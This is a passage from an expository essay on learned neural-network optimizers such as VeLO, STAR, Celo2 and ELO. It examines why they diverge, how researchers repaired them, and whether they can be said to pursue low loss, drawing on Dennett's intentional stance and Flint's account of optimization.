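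For each action in the batch, PPO estimates an advantage A, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that situation. It also computes r, the probability of the action under the updated policy divided by its probability when the batch was collected. The policy's part of the objective is the average of

min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where clip keeps r within the stated range. The optimizer tries to make this average large, or equivalently to make its negative, the loss, small. Suppose that an action had a probability of 0.20 and an advantage of 1, and that ε is 0.2. Raising the probability to 0.24 improves the objective, but raising it further gains nothing. In the next batch, 0.24 becomes the new starting point and r goes back to 1.

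This is called a surrogate loss because it stands in for the reward over a short stretch of training. Its value is a poor measure of how well the ant walks. At the start of each batch r is 1, so the average equals the average advantage, which should be about zero for a policy compared with itself, whether the ant is walking or motionless. PPO also adds a term for errors in predicting future reward, and those errors can grow when the ant starts earning more reward. VeLO's signals for a rising or falling loss may therefore be of little use here, and a loss that doesn't fall may not be a failure.

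In *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?*, Goldie, Lu and colleagues (2024) identify three problems that make reinforcement learning hard for optimizers. The first is non-stationarity, which means that the training problem changes from batch to batch, although it stays fixed within a batch. The second is plasticity loss, in which a network becomes less able to learn new things, partly because some of its units stop responding to any input. The third is exploration. A policy that improves only by small steps from its current behaviour can settle on something mediocre and never discover anything better.

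Their optimizer, OPEN, has inputs for the first two problems: how far training has progressed overall and on the current batch, how deep in the network each parameter lies, and how inactive the unit it feeds has become. For exploration, OPEN can add random noise to the policy's weights, and it learns how much to add during meta-training. The team meta-trained OPEN directly on reinforcement learning and selected it only for the final reward.

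When the team meta-trained OPEN on one environment at a time, it beat every other optimizer tested, including Adam and VeLO, on three of four simple video games. On the ant task, it did about as well as hand-designed optimizers. When one optimizer had to handle all four games, only OPEN had a higher combined score than Adam. A learned optimizer that was meta-trained on the same games, but received only gradients, momentum and the current weights, did much worse. Unfamiliarity therefore can't be the whole reason learned optimizers do poorly at reinforcement learning. In a test on a shortened version of one game, removing the input for inactive units greatly reduced OPEN's reward, which suggests that VeLO's lack of such an input could matter.

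Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) report more mixed results in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* They compared a version of OPEN meta-trained on the four games with an optimizer very similar to Adam that a language model had proposed. OPEN did well on the games used in its meta-training, but the simpler optimizer did better in other environments. The simpler optimizer had the advantage of a learning rate tuned for each environment. Still, the result suggests that distribution shift remains a problem after meta-training on reinforcement learning.

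In the same comparison, an optimizer with no memory of its own and no special inputs failed to train the ant even though it had been meta-trained on that task. This was a single meta-training run, but the failure can't be due to a shift to an unfamiliar task.

The excuse that VeLO had no fixed loss to lower fits PPO but not evolution strategies, the other method used to train the ant. Evolution strategies score policies directly by the reward they earn. A given set of weights has the same expected reward at the end of training as at the beginning, so the optimizer has a fixed target. If the lack of a fixed target were the main obstacle, VeLO should have done better with evolution strategies than with PPO. Instead, the ant learned to walk with PPO but only stood still with evolution strategies.

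The difficulty of exploration is a better reason to discount the motionless ant. Goldie and colleagues tested OPEN on Deep Sea, a task in which every move to the right carries a small penalty, but moving right every time earns a large reward. The gradient points towards moving left, so an optimizer that follows it ends up with a poor policy. The ant may stand still for a similar reason, since Metz and colleagues describe standing still as a local minimum.

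But Adam got the ant out of that trap with gradients from the same method and no special noise. VeLO evidently lacked something Adam had, but the result doesn't show whether a shaped rule or an optimizer that pursues a goal would be more likely to lack it.

### Pursuing low loss in some conditions only

So far the question has been whether an optimizer pursues low loss, as though one answer had to cover every run. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, makes the answer depend on how well we can predict the system, and this can vary with the conditions. He describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move:

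- From the physical stance, we work out what its circuits will do from the laws of nature.
- From the design stance, we follow its program and assume that every part does its job.
- From the intentional stance, we ask what the best move would be, given the computer's information and the goal of winning.

Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complicated for an opponent to predict in either of the first two ways, so the intentional stance worked best. Dennett calls a system whose behaviour we can predict this way an intentional system. The choice of stance is practical, so the same person can treat the computer as a rational opponent during a game and as a machine when repairing it.

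The intentional stance can also fail. Dennett observes that when people surprise us, we first suppose that they didn't know something or wanted something else, and only later doubt their rationality. If someone remains too unpredictable, we may stop using their reasons to predict what they will do and rely instead on patterns we have noticed in their responses, which he calls a species of design stance.

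VeLO could be treated the same way. On small tasks like those in its meta-training, assuming that it will find a way to a low loss gives good predictions that nobody could get by working through the LSTM's arithmetic by hand. On the 100-million-parameter language model, the same assumption predicts the wrong result, and a mechanistic explanation, the runaway growth of the weights, works better. VeLO would then count as pursuing low loss on the small tasks but not on the language model, and its failure on the language model wouldn't change how it counts on the small tasks.

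Dennett attributes goals to evolved creatures on the grounds that, if natural selection has shaped the inhabitants of a distant planet, we can expect them to respond appropriately to at least some of the more common events in their environment. This suggests drawing the boundary for VeLO by how common a condition was in its meta-training. Short runs on small networks were common, runs near 200,000 steps were rare, and models with billions of parameters were absent. We therefore have the least reason to expect sensible behaviour where many of the failures occur.

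An advantage of this approach is that we can attribute low loss as a goal without claiming that it explains every run, and each failure helps to locate the limits of the attribution. We can also test excuses. For example, someone might say that VeLO did badly after its planned last step because it had no information that training would continue. If so, VeLO should do better when the user corrects the planned number of steps, and Metz and colleagues found that it did. But we would expect the same improvement if VeLO were a rule given an unfamiliar input, so the test supports the excuse without showing that VeLO has a goal.

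One drawback is that whether a system counts as having a goal depends partly on the observer. Dennett recommends the intentional stance when we expect a system to be well designed and doubt that we could practically predict it another way. Gradient descent on the toy loss φ² is easy to predict from its formula, so we don't need to attribute a goal to it. VeLO is much harder to predict, so we have more reason to attribute one. But if researchers learned to predict VeLO's updates from a short formula, we would have less reason to do so, even though VeLO hadn't changed.

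Explaining VeLO by its design instead is also less simple than it sounds. In *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2013) argue that Dennett's design stance is ambiguous between an "intentional designer stance" and a "teleological design stance", and that once we separate them, design no longer sits between the physical and intentional stances. The distinction matters for VeLO because engineers chose its inputs and architecture, but meta-training found θ. The engineers' intentions can therefore explain why VeLO receives the loss, but not what θ does with it.

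The philosopher Stephen Stich thinks that Dennett's account is close to the truth but has two faults. One, he argues in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), a reprint of an essay from the early 1980s, is its reliance on ideal rationality. The intentional stance predicts that a system will do what it ought to do, so it is little help in predicting the particular mistakes an imperfect system will make. That is a serious gap for learned optimizers, because their mistakes are what we are trying to interpret. Stich proposes a version of the account that drops the assumption of ideal rationality.

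Stich also objects to Dennett's instrumentalism, the position that the beliefs and desires we attribute to a system are tools for predicting it and need not correspond to anything inside it. He recounts Dennett's example of two robots built to act like a woman called Mary. One works through the same internal processes as Mary, while the other reaches the same actions by a different computation. From the intentional stance, all three have the same beliefs and desires.

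Treating the two robots alike seems reasonable if they would act alike in every situation, but two optimizers might act alike only on familiar tasks. Suppose one reduces its step size when the loss stops falling, and the other does so after a fixed fraction of the run. If the loss usually stops falling at about that point, the assumption that an optimizer pursues low loss predicts both equally well, though only the first is guided by the loss. To tell them apart, someone would have to make the loss level off early and see which optimizer then reduces its step size.

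## Why the updates go wrong, and what the repairs changed

When a learned optimizer raises the loss, it may not be aiming to lower it, or it may only be taking steps of the wrong length. The loss curve looks the same in both cases. Researchers have repaired many of these failures, and the changes they had to make are better evidence than the curve of what the optimizers lacked.

### Steps that are too long

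As an illustration, take the simplest possible learned optimizer, with a single weight θ. It multiplies the gradient by θ and subtracts the result. The network it trains also has a single weight, φ, and its loss is

½λφ²

Here λ is the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope steepens away from the minimum. (The earlier toy loss, φ², has a curvature of 2.) The gradient is λφ, so each step multiplies φ by

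1 − θλ

The run converges if this number lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose that meta-training has two tasks, with curvatures of 1 and 4, and selects the θ with the best result on the worse of the two. That θ is 0.4. A larger value would overshoot more on the steep task, and a smaller one would make slower progress on the shallow task. Meta-training then ends, and the optimizer meets other curvatures:

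| Curvature | Each step multiplies φ by | Loss after 10 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (in meta-training) | 0.6 | 0.00004 |
| 4 (in meta-training) | −0.6 | 0.00004 |
| 4.9 | −0.96 | 0.44 |
| 5.1 | −1.04 | 2.2 |
| 6 | −1.4 | 837 |

When the curvature is above 5, every step moves φ further from the minimum. At a curvature of 6, only one and a half times that of the steepest practice task, the loss grows about 840-fold in ten steps. The same θ produces every row of the table, so the result in the bottom row can't be due to the optimizer losing a goal it had in the top row. As with the earlier toy run, an agent that wanted a low loss but misjudged the curvature could make exactly the same updates.

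A longer run can do similar damage. At a curvature of 5.000625, the loss grows by about 0.05% per step. After 2,000 steps it is 2.7 times as large, which could easily go unnoticed in a network where this weight contributes little to the total. After 200,000 steps it is about 10⁴³ times as large, more than a standard 32-bit floating-point number can hold. A real loss wouldn't keep the same curvature for that long, but the example shows how a flaw too small to matter within the meta-training horizon can ruin a longer run.

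If the practice runs are simply lengthened, one diverging run can outweigh everything that meta-training learns from the others. At a curvature of 6, lowering θ from 0.4 to 0.399 reduces the loss after ten steps by about 69 times its starting value. After 100 steps, the loss itself is about 10²⁹ times its starting value. *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization* (Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2022) shows that this happens more generally. On a noisy quadratic loss with many weights, instability in inner training usually makes the meta-training gradients unstable too, and their size and variance grow without limit as runs get longer.

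The calculation shows only that a badly scaled step is enough to cause a divergence, and it is less clear how many of the real failures had this cause. ELU units may have changed the curvature of the loss that the 2016 optimizer was applied to, but Lv and colleagues reported loss values rather than curvatures. VeLO's failure on the 100-million-parameter language model, where the weights kept growing, looks more like a steady drift than a series of overshoots.

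### Hand-designed optimizers have the same limit

Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate α follows the same formula with α in place of θ, so on a quadratic loss it diverges whenever the curvature exceeds 2/α. *How Does Gradient Descent Work?* (Cohen, 2026) treats this oscillation as textbook background and argues that gradient descent is the simplest optimizer in deep learning that researchers don't yet understand. Harrison and colleagues note that neural network training predictably reaches this curvature limit, though only approximately, because each step uses a small batch of data.

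People get around the limit by retuning the learning rate for each task. When Moudgil and colleagues tuned AdamW, a widely used variant of Adam, the best learning rate was about 0.02 for a language model with 30 million parameters and 0.0002 for one with 1.3 billion. AdamW's reliability on large models therefore depends partly on someone lowering the learning rate a hundredfold. VeLO has no learning rate for users to tune, because it sets the step size itself.

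So learned optimizers aren't alone in diverging outside familiar conditions, but they can fail in one way that plain gradient descent can't. A gradient descent step always points downhill on the current batch, so a short enough step will lower the loss on that batch. A learned rule doesn't guarantee this, and on unfamiliar inputs its update can point uphill. Shortening the step then only makes the loss rise more slowly.

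### A basin with an edge

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* builds limits like these into the definition of optimization. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. For example, a ball in a valley rolls back if someone pushes it up the slope. But every basin has an edge, and a ball placed outside the valley rolls somewhere else.

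Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It uses gradient descent on (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is √2, with a step size of 0.001. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the next steps will start to correct the change. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

The essay claims that the program recovers from any number the computer can represent, but the arithmetic contradicts this. The gradient is 4x(x² − 2), so each step multiplies x by

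1 − 0.004(x² − 2)

When x is large, this brings it closer to zero only if x² − 2 is less than 500. The limit is therefore the square root of 502, or about 22.4. An estimate of 22 is just inside it and an estimate of 23 just outside:

| Step | Estimate overwritten with 22 | Estimate overwritten with 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 23 |
| 1 | −20.4 | −25.5 |
| 2 | 13.5 | 40.5 |
| 3 | 3.8 | −225 |
| 4 | 3.6 | about 45,000 |
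| Later | Settles at 1.414 | Grows until the number overflows |

The first multiplier is 1 − 0.004 × 482, or −0.928, for a starting value of 22, and 1 − 0.004 × 527, or −1.108, for 23. Some smaller starting values also lead to a wrong answer. If the program starts at 17, its next estimate is about −2.5, and it settles at −√2. If it starts at 0, where the gradient is zero, it stops at once.

With other loss functions, the boundary of convergence can be much harder to find. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) examines a loss that depends on the product of two vectors, and finds that the boundary between starting points that converge and those that don't is a fractal. Near it, a tiny change in the starting point can determine whether the run diverges.

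Flint's program is about as clear a case of optimization as there is, yet it fails when it starts from 23. A failure outside a system's basin therefore doesn't show that the system wasn't optimizing inside it. But a system can optimize in this sense without pursuing a goal. The ball in the valley counts as an optimizing system, even though it would roll into a dead end without trying another route.

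Flint compares this ball with one accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. A barrier across the slope stops the ball on its own, but the robot can lift its ball over. Flint places both systems on a continuous scale of robustness. The comparison still helps in judging repairs to learned optimizers, because a repair could widen the valley or add something like the robot, which acts differently when progress stops.

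### A built-in push downhill

Harrison and colleagues changed the 197-weight optimizer mentioned at the beginning as little as they could and called the result STAR, for "stabilized through ample regularization". Its main addition is a conventional descent step, based on Adam and a form of momentum, that goes into the update without passing through the learned network. The network adds its own contribution to the update and also controls the size of the conventional step.

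The one-weight example shows what this does. Let the built-in step be αg and the learned contribution pg, so that the whole update is (α + p)g. The run stays stable, in the sense that φ doesn't grow, if

−α ≤ p ≤ 2/λ − α

This is a one-weight version of a theorem that Harrison and colleagues prove for many weights. Without a learned contribution, it reduces to the limit for gradient descent.

If the curvature is 5, then without a built-in step p has to lie between 0 and 0.4, and any negative value sends φ uphill. With a built-in step of 0.1, p can lie between −0.1 and 0.3. The range is no wider, but zero now lies inside it instead of at its edge, so a learned network that contributes little or nothing on an unfamiliar task does no harm.

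The second change makes small learned contributions more likely. During meta-training, the team applied heavy weight decay to the part of θ that produces the learned contribution, which keeps it small on inputs of a reasonable size. They also divided the contribution by a running estimate of the gradient's size, as Adam does with its steps.

Harrison and colleagues meta-trained STAR and the original optimizer on 2,000-step runs with a small image classifier. The original diverged on longer runs, while STAR continued to perform well for almost 100 times as many steps as in meta-training. STAR also did no worse than the original on the meta-training runs.

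They then tested the version trained on a single small clothing-image classifier on four other models: a larger classifier, a residual network, an LSTM language model and a small Transformer. The original optimizer diverged on all four. STAR kept lowering the loss on all four if the team chose the right strength of weight decay, and its results were comparable to those of a tuned Adam. The Transformer had 175 times as many parameters as the clothing classifier and trained for five times as many steps, but it was still small compared with the models on which VeLO failed.

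STAR's network receives the current weight, various averages of past gradients and the step number. It doesn't receive the loss, and neither did the optimizer it replaced. The repair removed the divergence, but the optimizer's only information about whether a run was diverging still came from the gradients.

### Leaving the step size to people

In February 2026, Moudgil and colleagues went further and removed the choice of step size from the learned optimizer. In their optimizer, Celo2, a learned network produces an update for each weight matrix. Celo2 then rescales the update so that its typical size (its root mean square) is 1, and multiplies it by a step size that the user sets. It also uses a procedure from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer from 2024, to even out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it. AdamW handles the remaining parameters, such as biases.

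Fixing the size of each update prevents the kind of runaway growth in the weights seen with VeLO, though the loss can still be high. In the ImageNet test described below, the step size was at most 0.000046 and the run lasted 50,000 steps. Even if every update had pointed the same way, the updates could have changed a weight matrix's typical size by no more than 2.3. The run also used weight decay of 0.1, under which a matrix that starts with a typical size below 10 can never exceed 10, whatever the learned network outputs.

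Meta-training took 4.5 hours on one GPU, compared with VeLO's 4,000 TPU-months. The practice tasks were four image classification problems with pictures shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, in runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. The team then tested the finished optimizer on three of the kinds of shift that had defeated VeLO:

| Shift | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A language model of 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the practice networks | Stable, with a lower loss than tuned AdamW and VeLO |
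| Run length | A Vision Transformer on ImageNet for 50,000 steps, 25 times the longest practice run | Reached VeLO's final validation loss in about half the steps |
| Reinforcement learning | Three Atari games with PPO | Level with tuned AdamW, while VeLO stagnated at a much lower score |

VeLO's meta-training included Vision Transformers and ImageNet images, while Celo2's included neither. The design of the update evidently matters more than whether meta-training included similar tasks.

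The Atari result also weakens the explanation that VeLO did poorly under PPO because it had no fixed loss to lower. Celo2 had no fixed loss there either, and had been trained only on image classification, yet it still worked. It may have helped that Celo2 doesn't use the loss at all. In the code that Moudgil and colleagues print, the learned network's inputs are the current weights, the gradients and running averages of past gradients. Their summary of the algorithm passes the loss to the routine that updates those averages, but the printed code doesn't use it.

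Experiments with a simpler version, without the procedure from Muon, show which changes mattered. The test was a language model of 30 million parameters, and the team tuned the step size each time:

| Version | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Complete recipe | 3.812 |
| No rescaling of updates | 3.961 |
| Rescaling added only after meta-training | 3.992 |
| Complete recipe, but without randomly rescaled practice tasks | 4.417 |

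Rescaling the updates helped only when it was present during meta-training, so it changes which θ meta-training finds as well as correcting bad updates. The largest effect came from randomly rescaling the weights of the practice networks, which exposed the optimizer to a much wider range of gradients. In the one-weight example, the equivalent would be practising on more curvatures than 1 and 4.

The optimizer trained this model reasonably well even without the rescaled updates, once someone had tuned its step size. Moudgil and colleagues think the tuning is essential. Their previous optimizer, Celo, learned its step-size schedule as well as its update rule, and they blame the learned schedule for Celo's failure on large tasks.

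Celo2 needs its step size tuned as much as AdamW does. Its best step size fell from 0.00046 on the 30-million-parameter model to 0.00002 on the largest one. At the highest step size tried, it did worse on the smaller model and became unstable on the Atari game Space Invaders.

A comparison with Muon also raises doubt about how much the learned network contributes. One version of Celo2 differs from Muon only in applying the evening-out procedure to the learned network's output instead of to ordinary momentum, which is a one-line formula. When both were used to train a language model of 124 million parameters, Celo2 had the lower loss for most of the run, but the final validation losses were almost equal, at 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon.

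### Practising on the part that goes wrong

In July 2026, Huang and colleagues kept the form of the update, which STAR and Celo2 had changed, and instead changed the practice runs used in meta-training. Their method, ELO ("Efficient Long-hOrizon learning"), is based on the observation that errors in inner training accumulate. The state of the network at step 1,000 depends on every earlier mistake, so late steps are more likely to go wrong than early ones. Yet practice runs normally start from a fresh network, so meta-training spends much more time on the early steps, which the optimizer has already learned to handle, than on the late ones.

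ELO deals with this by storing the complete state of training from the step in each practice run where the loss was lowest, after which the run either diverged or stopped improving. The next practice run starts from the stored state with a probability of 0.8, and otherwise from a fresh network. A resumed run can store a new state in turn, so practice can continue far beyond the nominal limit of 2,000 steps. With a probability of 0.9, it reached step 91,221.

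On its own, this made meta-training unstable, because an optimizer that can't yet train anything learns little from the hardest part of a run. Huang and colleagues therefore start by training the learned optimizer to imitate a hand-designed one, rewarding it only for matching the direction and size of updates from AdamW or Muon. The weight on imitation then falls steadily to zero as the weight on low loss rises. Imitation alone improved the results substantially. Adding the stored states improved them further, with a larger benefit later in the run.

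The team applied ELO to Celo2 and to a simple learned optimizer like the one STAR was based on, then trained two standard image classifiers on ImageNet for 50,000 steps. The table gives their accuracy on validation images.

| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple learned optimizer | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| The same, meta-trained with ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
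| Celo2, meta-trained with ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |

Accuracy on new images is only indirect evidence about the training loss, and each optimizer used the amount of data augmentation (random changes to the training images) that suited it. Still, the first two rows are the cleanest comparison in this literature for deciding what a failing optimizer lacked. The simple optimizer has the same inputs and the same range of possible updates in both rows, and only θ differs. Its poor result on the Vision Transformer therefore can't be due to missing information or a lack of suitable updates. If it was pursuing a low loss, it lacked the skill to use its inputs to choose good updates.

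Neither version receives the loss as an input. The 39 inputs are the weight, the gradient, various statistics of past gradients and 11 numbers that encode the step. ELO uses the loss to decide where practice should resume, but only during meta-training.

ELO also shows that Celo2 was stable but not as good as its design allowed. With the new meta-training, the same design reached a lower loss on language models of 30 million, 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters. It beat Muon on the two smaller models, but Muon had the lowest loss on the largest. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers still generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. The optimizers were meta-trained on only four tiny image tasks, and the team expects larger-scale meta-training to help. The remaining failure is of the mildest kind, since the optimizer trains the model properly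 but reaches a higher loss than a rival.

### Reusing old gradients

Most of these repairs leave the step size to a person. The optimizer in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, from October 2026, sets its own. It stores averages of past gradients over separate stretches of the run, shorter for recent steps and longer for older ones. For each group of up to 256 parameters, a small network sets the weight of each average. The weights are never negative and always add up to one. The network also predicts a scale for the resulting update, limited to between 0 and 2.

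This design limits how badly an update can go wrong. Every update is a blend of gradients the run has produced, so the network can't introduce an unrelated direction. Blending also helps with overshooting, since gradients that alternate in sign partly cancel when averaged. The optimizer can also adjust the scale, but under the published formula, once θ is fixed, the largest possible scale is less than 2.72 times the smallest. If a task needs steps 100 times shorter than usual, changing the scale alone can't produce them.

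The practice runs lasted only 160 steps, but the finished optimizer remained stable while training a small BERT model for 100,000 steps. Its final validation loss was 3.463, compared with 3.810 for Adam. On a small GPT model trained for 50,000 steps, its loss was 4.250, compared with 4.268 for Adam.

These results are less impressive because Adam used its default settings instead of being tuned for the task. Adam also trained part of each language model in the learned optimizer's runs, the layers that turn words into numbers and back. When the learned optimizer had to train everything, it finished behind Adam on both models, with 3.889 against 3.815 on BERT and 4.299 against 4.268 on GPT. It was still stable, so its stability over long runs didn't depend on Adam's help.

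### How each view reads the repairs

Someone who thinks that learned optimizers pursued low loss all along can point out that none of the repairs added a representation of a goal or a signal of whether the loss was rising. The repairs changed the size of the updates, supplied a reliable direction or improved the practice. If that was enough to train a network a million times larger than the practice networks, the optimizers seem to have lacked competence rather than the goal.

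An optimizer can reach a low loss without aiming at it, contrary to what this argument assumes. At a curvature of 6, the one-weight optimizer diverges when θ is 0.4 and converges when θ is 0.3. That it can be repaired so easily, by changing one number, is no reason to think it was pursuing a low loss when θ was 0.4.

On the shaped-rule view, the learned optimizers never had a goal, so the repairs did not need to involve one. Each repair gave the rule a better shape. In Flint's terms, the repairs widened the valley and added nothing resembling the robot. Some researchers do add guards that monitor the loss and intervene when it rises, but these sit outside the learned rule. The view has a good case for the repaired optimizers but a weaker one for the optimizers before repair, because changing how an optimizer makes its updates does not rule out that it was already pursuing low loss.

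Both views predict that better-scaled steps will help, so the success of the repairs is little evidence for one over the other. But it does weaken the argument that diverging runs show an optimizer has no goal. The simple learned optimizer did very badly on the Vision Transformer with one θ and well with another, although it had no access to the loss either time. Likewise, STAR and the optimizer it replaced differ in their steps but not in their access to the loss, and only one of them diverged. Whether an optimizer breaks down seems to depend on how well its steps suit the task, which can change while its access to the loss stays the same.

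STAR is a slightly awkward case for this argument because its built-in step makes it follow the gradient more closely. By the standard of Rosenblueth and colleagues, the repair therefore made it more purposeful as well as more stable. But plain gradient descent is also purposeful by that standard, so the standard doesn't support the view that divergence shows a lack of purpose.

Success on unfamiliar tasks is equally weak evidence of goal pursuit. Celo2 reached a low loss on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, but parts that people designed, rather than its learned network, handle much of the optimization. On the smaller language model, replacing the learned network with momentum worked nearly as well.

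The outcome does guide the choice of step size. To use Celo2, with or without ELO, researchers train the same model with several step sizes, usually seven, and keep the one that gives the best result. If all seven runs diverged, they would try smaller steps. This is goal pursuit, but by the researchers rather than the optimizer. VeLO sets its step sizes automatically, so comparing it with Celo2 partly measures the effect of this manual tuning.

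## Whether a learned optimizer responds to its own failure

If a system pursues low loss, receives a signal that the loss is rising and can take smaller steps, it should usually do something about the rise, while a shaped rule need not. Most of the optimizers described so far can't be judged this way, because the 2016 design, STAR and Celo2 never receive the loss. VeLO does, and Metz and colleagues say this could let it detect divergence.

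### What VeLO receives and what it can change

VeLO's information about the loss is often ambiguous. Metz and colleagues plotted it during a run on a small LSTM language model, whose loss fell until about step 5,000 and then leveled off. The comparison over the shortest stretches of training stayed near 0 throughout because the loss varied so much from batch to batch. A comparison over longer stretches was negative until the loss leveled off, and one over even longer stretches stayed near −1, the value for a falling loss, for the whole run. VeLO has to combine these conflicting inputs to react to trouble. It could recognize a sudden explosion more easily than a slow rise, such as the 0.05% per step in the one-weight example, because noise would hide the slow rise at first.

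VeLO can take smaller steps. Its update to each parameter is

0.001 × d × exp(0.001c) × ‖φ‖

Here d comes from the small network that runs for every parameter, c comes from the LSTM, and ‖φ‖ is the overall size of the parameter's tensor. Lowering c or d shortens the step. In three test runs, the step sizes for different tensors differed by up to a factor of a million. When Metz and colleagues compared Transformers of four widths, VeLO took smaller steps on the wider ones, the same adjustment people make when they tune a learning rate by hand.

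A drawback of the formula is that the steps grow with the weights. If each update pushed a tensor's weights outwards by 0.1% of their size, the weights would be about 22,000 times larger after 10,000 steps. To prevent this, VeLO would have to keep lowering c or d as the weights grew. This compounding may partly explain why the weights of the 100-million-parameter language model grew so large, although Metz and colleagues attribute the growth to the size of the experiment.

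### Past the planned end

The planned number of steps strongly influences VeLO's updates. VeLO usually increases its step size quickly at the start, cuts it, raises it slowly for much of the run and cuts it again near the end, when the loss drops sharply. Entering a smaller number of steps compresses this schedule. When Rezk and colleagues set the planned number to three quarters of the available steps, VeLO reached the target validation loss 6% sooner on ImageNet and 18% sooner on the molecule task, but 3% later on the MRI scans. Both a system that pursued a low final loss and a fixed schedule scaled to the planned length would progress faster if given fewer steps.

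The two explanations' predictions differ more when the planned number of steps is wrong. In Metz and colleagues' experiment on 620 tasks, described earlier, continuing past the planned end was most often the worst of the four methods, and raising the planned number to the new total was most often the best. A single uninterrupted run, included for comparison, beat all four in 38% of tasks.

The difference between carrying on and raising the planned number is informative because both methods start from the same network, keep the same memory and give VeLO the loss. VeLO can evidently produce updates that train the network better, since the same θ produces them once the planned number is right. With the wrong number, a slowly rising loss was not enough to make it do so.

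How unfamiliar the wrong number makes VeLO's inputs is easy to calculate. VeLO receives its progress through the run as nine values of the form

tanh(10(t/T − s))

where t is the current step, T is the planned number of steps, and s takes nine values from 0.03 to 1.1. Each input switches from about −1 to about 1 as the run passes the fraction s. During a normal run, t/T never exceeds 1, so the input with s = 1.1 never rises above −0.76 and the one with s = 1 never rises above 0. Metz and colleagues' example was an image classifier with 8,000 planned steps and 12,000 more afterwards. By step 11,200, all nine inputs are above 0.99, and they barely change for the remaining 8,800 steps. VeLO never received this combination in meta-training, and its clock has in effect stopped.

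An optimizer that competently pursues low loss might also fail in this state. The LSTM mixes all its inputs, so extreme clock values can push its memory into a condition that never occurred in meta-training, whatever the loss inputs are. It could then lose any ability it had to use the loss. Results from an earlier stage of VeLO's meta-training fit this explanation. At that stage, VeLO had been meta-trained on runs of at most 20,000 steps and was unstable on some runs of 100,000. Metz and colleagues pooled the gradients from every ten steps, so that VeLO made only 10,000 updates. Training became more stable and reached lower losses. However, pooling also makes the gradients less noisy, so the familiar run length may not account for all of the improvement.

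VeLO also has trouble when its step count is correct but the network has already been partly trained. Metz and colleagues trained an image classifier with Adam for 8,000 steps and then switched to VeLO for 12,000. The loss spiked immediately after the switch. VeLO eventually did better than Adam would have done by continuing, but worse than VeLO did in 12,000 steps from random weights.

The likely cause is that VeLO rapidly increases its step size at the start of a run. Every run it was trained on began from random weights, where this does little harm because the network hasn't learned anything yet. On a partly trained network, the same increase can undo the progress made with Adam. The later recovery could mean that VeLO responded to the spike, but an optimizer that didn't use the loss and only followed the gradients could recover too.

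### Giving VeLO a different loss

Metz and colleagues also tested VeLO by changing its loss inputs directly. They trained an image classifier with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, large enough to overfit, meaning that it kept improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. In one run, VeLO received the training loss as usual. In another, it received the validation loss, while the gradients still came from the training data.

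The runs looked similar until overfitting began. VeLO then took smaller steps in the run with the validation loss, and the network overfitted less. This surprised Metz and colleagues because meta-training had involved no validation loss.

The result is evidence against the strictest version of the shaped-rule view, which holds that the loss inputs make no useful difference. The clock was the same in both runs, so the result also rules out that VeLO shortens its steps by the clock alone, as one of the two optimizers imagined in connection with Stich's objection does.

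The smaller steps slowed the fall in the training loss, which meta-training had selected VeLO to lower. This is compatible with the claim that VeLO pursues low loss, because the smaller steps were a sensible response to the loss values it received. Similarly, a thermostat beside a candle turns the heating off in a cold room, but it still regulates the temperature as well as its sensor allows.

"Take smaller steps when these inputs go up" is a fixed response, as a defender of the shaped-rule view could point out, but so is a thermostat's, and the thermostat meets the definition of goal pursuit used here. VeLO hasn't shown anything like the driver's ability to try another road when the first is closed. The experiment found one response on one task, using the kind of network and images that meta-training had included. The training was also healthy, so the experiment didn't test how VeLO responds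 to divergence.

VeLO could easily have learned to handle a loss that levels off without learning to handle one that explodes. The loss levels off in a great many practice runs, so meta-training had many chances to improve the response. Divergence probably became rarer as θ improved, which left meta-training fewer chances to select for a good way of recovering from it. An optimizer trained this way would be good at avoiding divergence on familiar tasks but bad at recovering when it happens on others.

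### Guards that watch the loss

Engineers can also add the missing response from outside. Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl (2022), in *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers*, combine a learned optimizer with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small batches of data. Their guard repeats four steps:

1. Make two copies of the network's current weights.
2. Train one copy with the learned optimizer and the other with SGD, for ten steps each on the same batches.
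3. Measure the average loss of both copies on ten fresh batches.
4. Keep the copy with the lower loss and discard the other.

The toy loss φ² shows why this works. If the learned rule uses the rate of 1.1, which makes the run diverge, and SGD uses 0.1, a guard that compares their results after a single step keeps SGD's, and the run converges.

In practice, one step is too few to judge by. Vítků and colleagues found that their learned optimizer typically began by raising the loss considerably, apparently while exploring the surroundings, and that it needed this stage to work. A guard that rejected every increase would have prevented its later progress. So even a sharp rise in loss isn't always a failure to pursue low loss, and always suppressing it could be a mistake.

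The learned optimizer in these tests closely resembled the 2016 design. Vítků and colleagues meta-trained it on 100-step runs with the same type of small sigmoid network. On that network and the same digit images, it beat SGD early on but began to diverge after about 1,000 steps. The guard then switched to SGD, and sometimes switched back when the learned optimizer was doing better. On convolutional networks, the learned optimizer diverged quickly, while the guarded version trained about as well as SGD alone.

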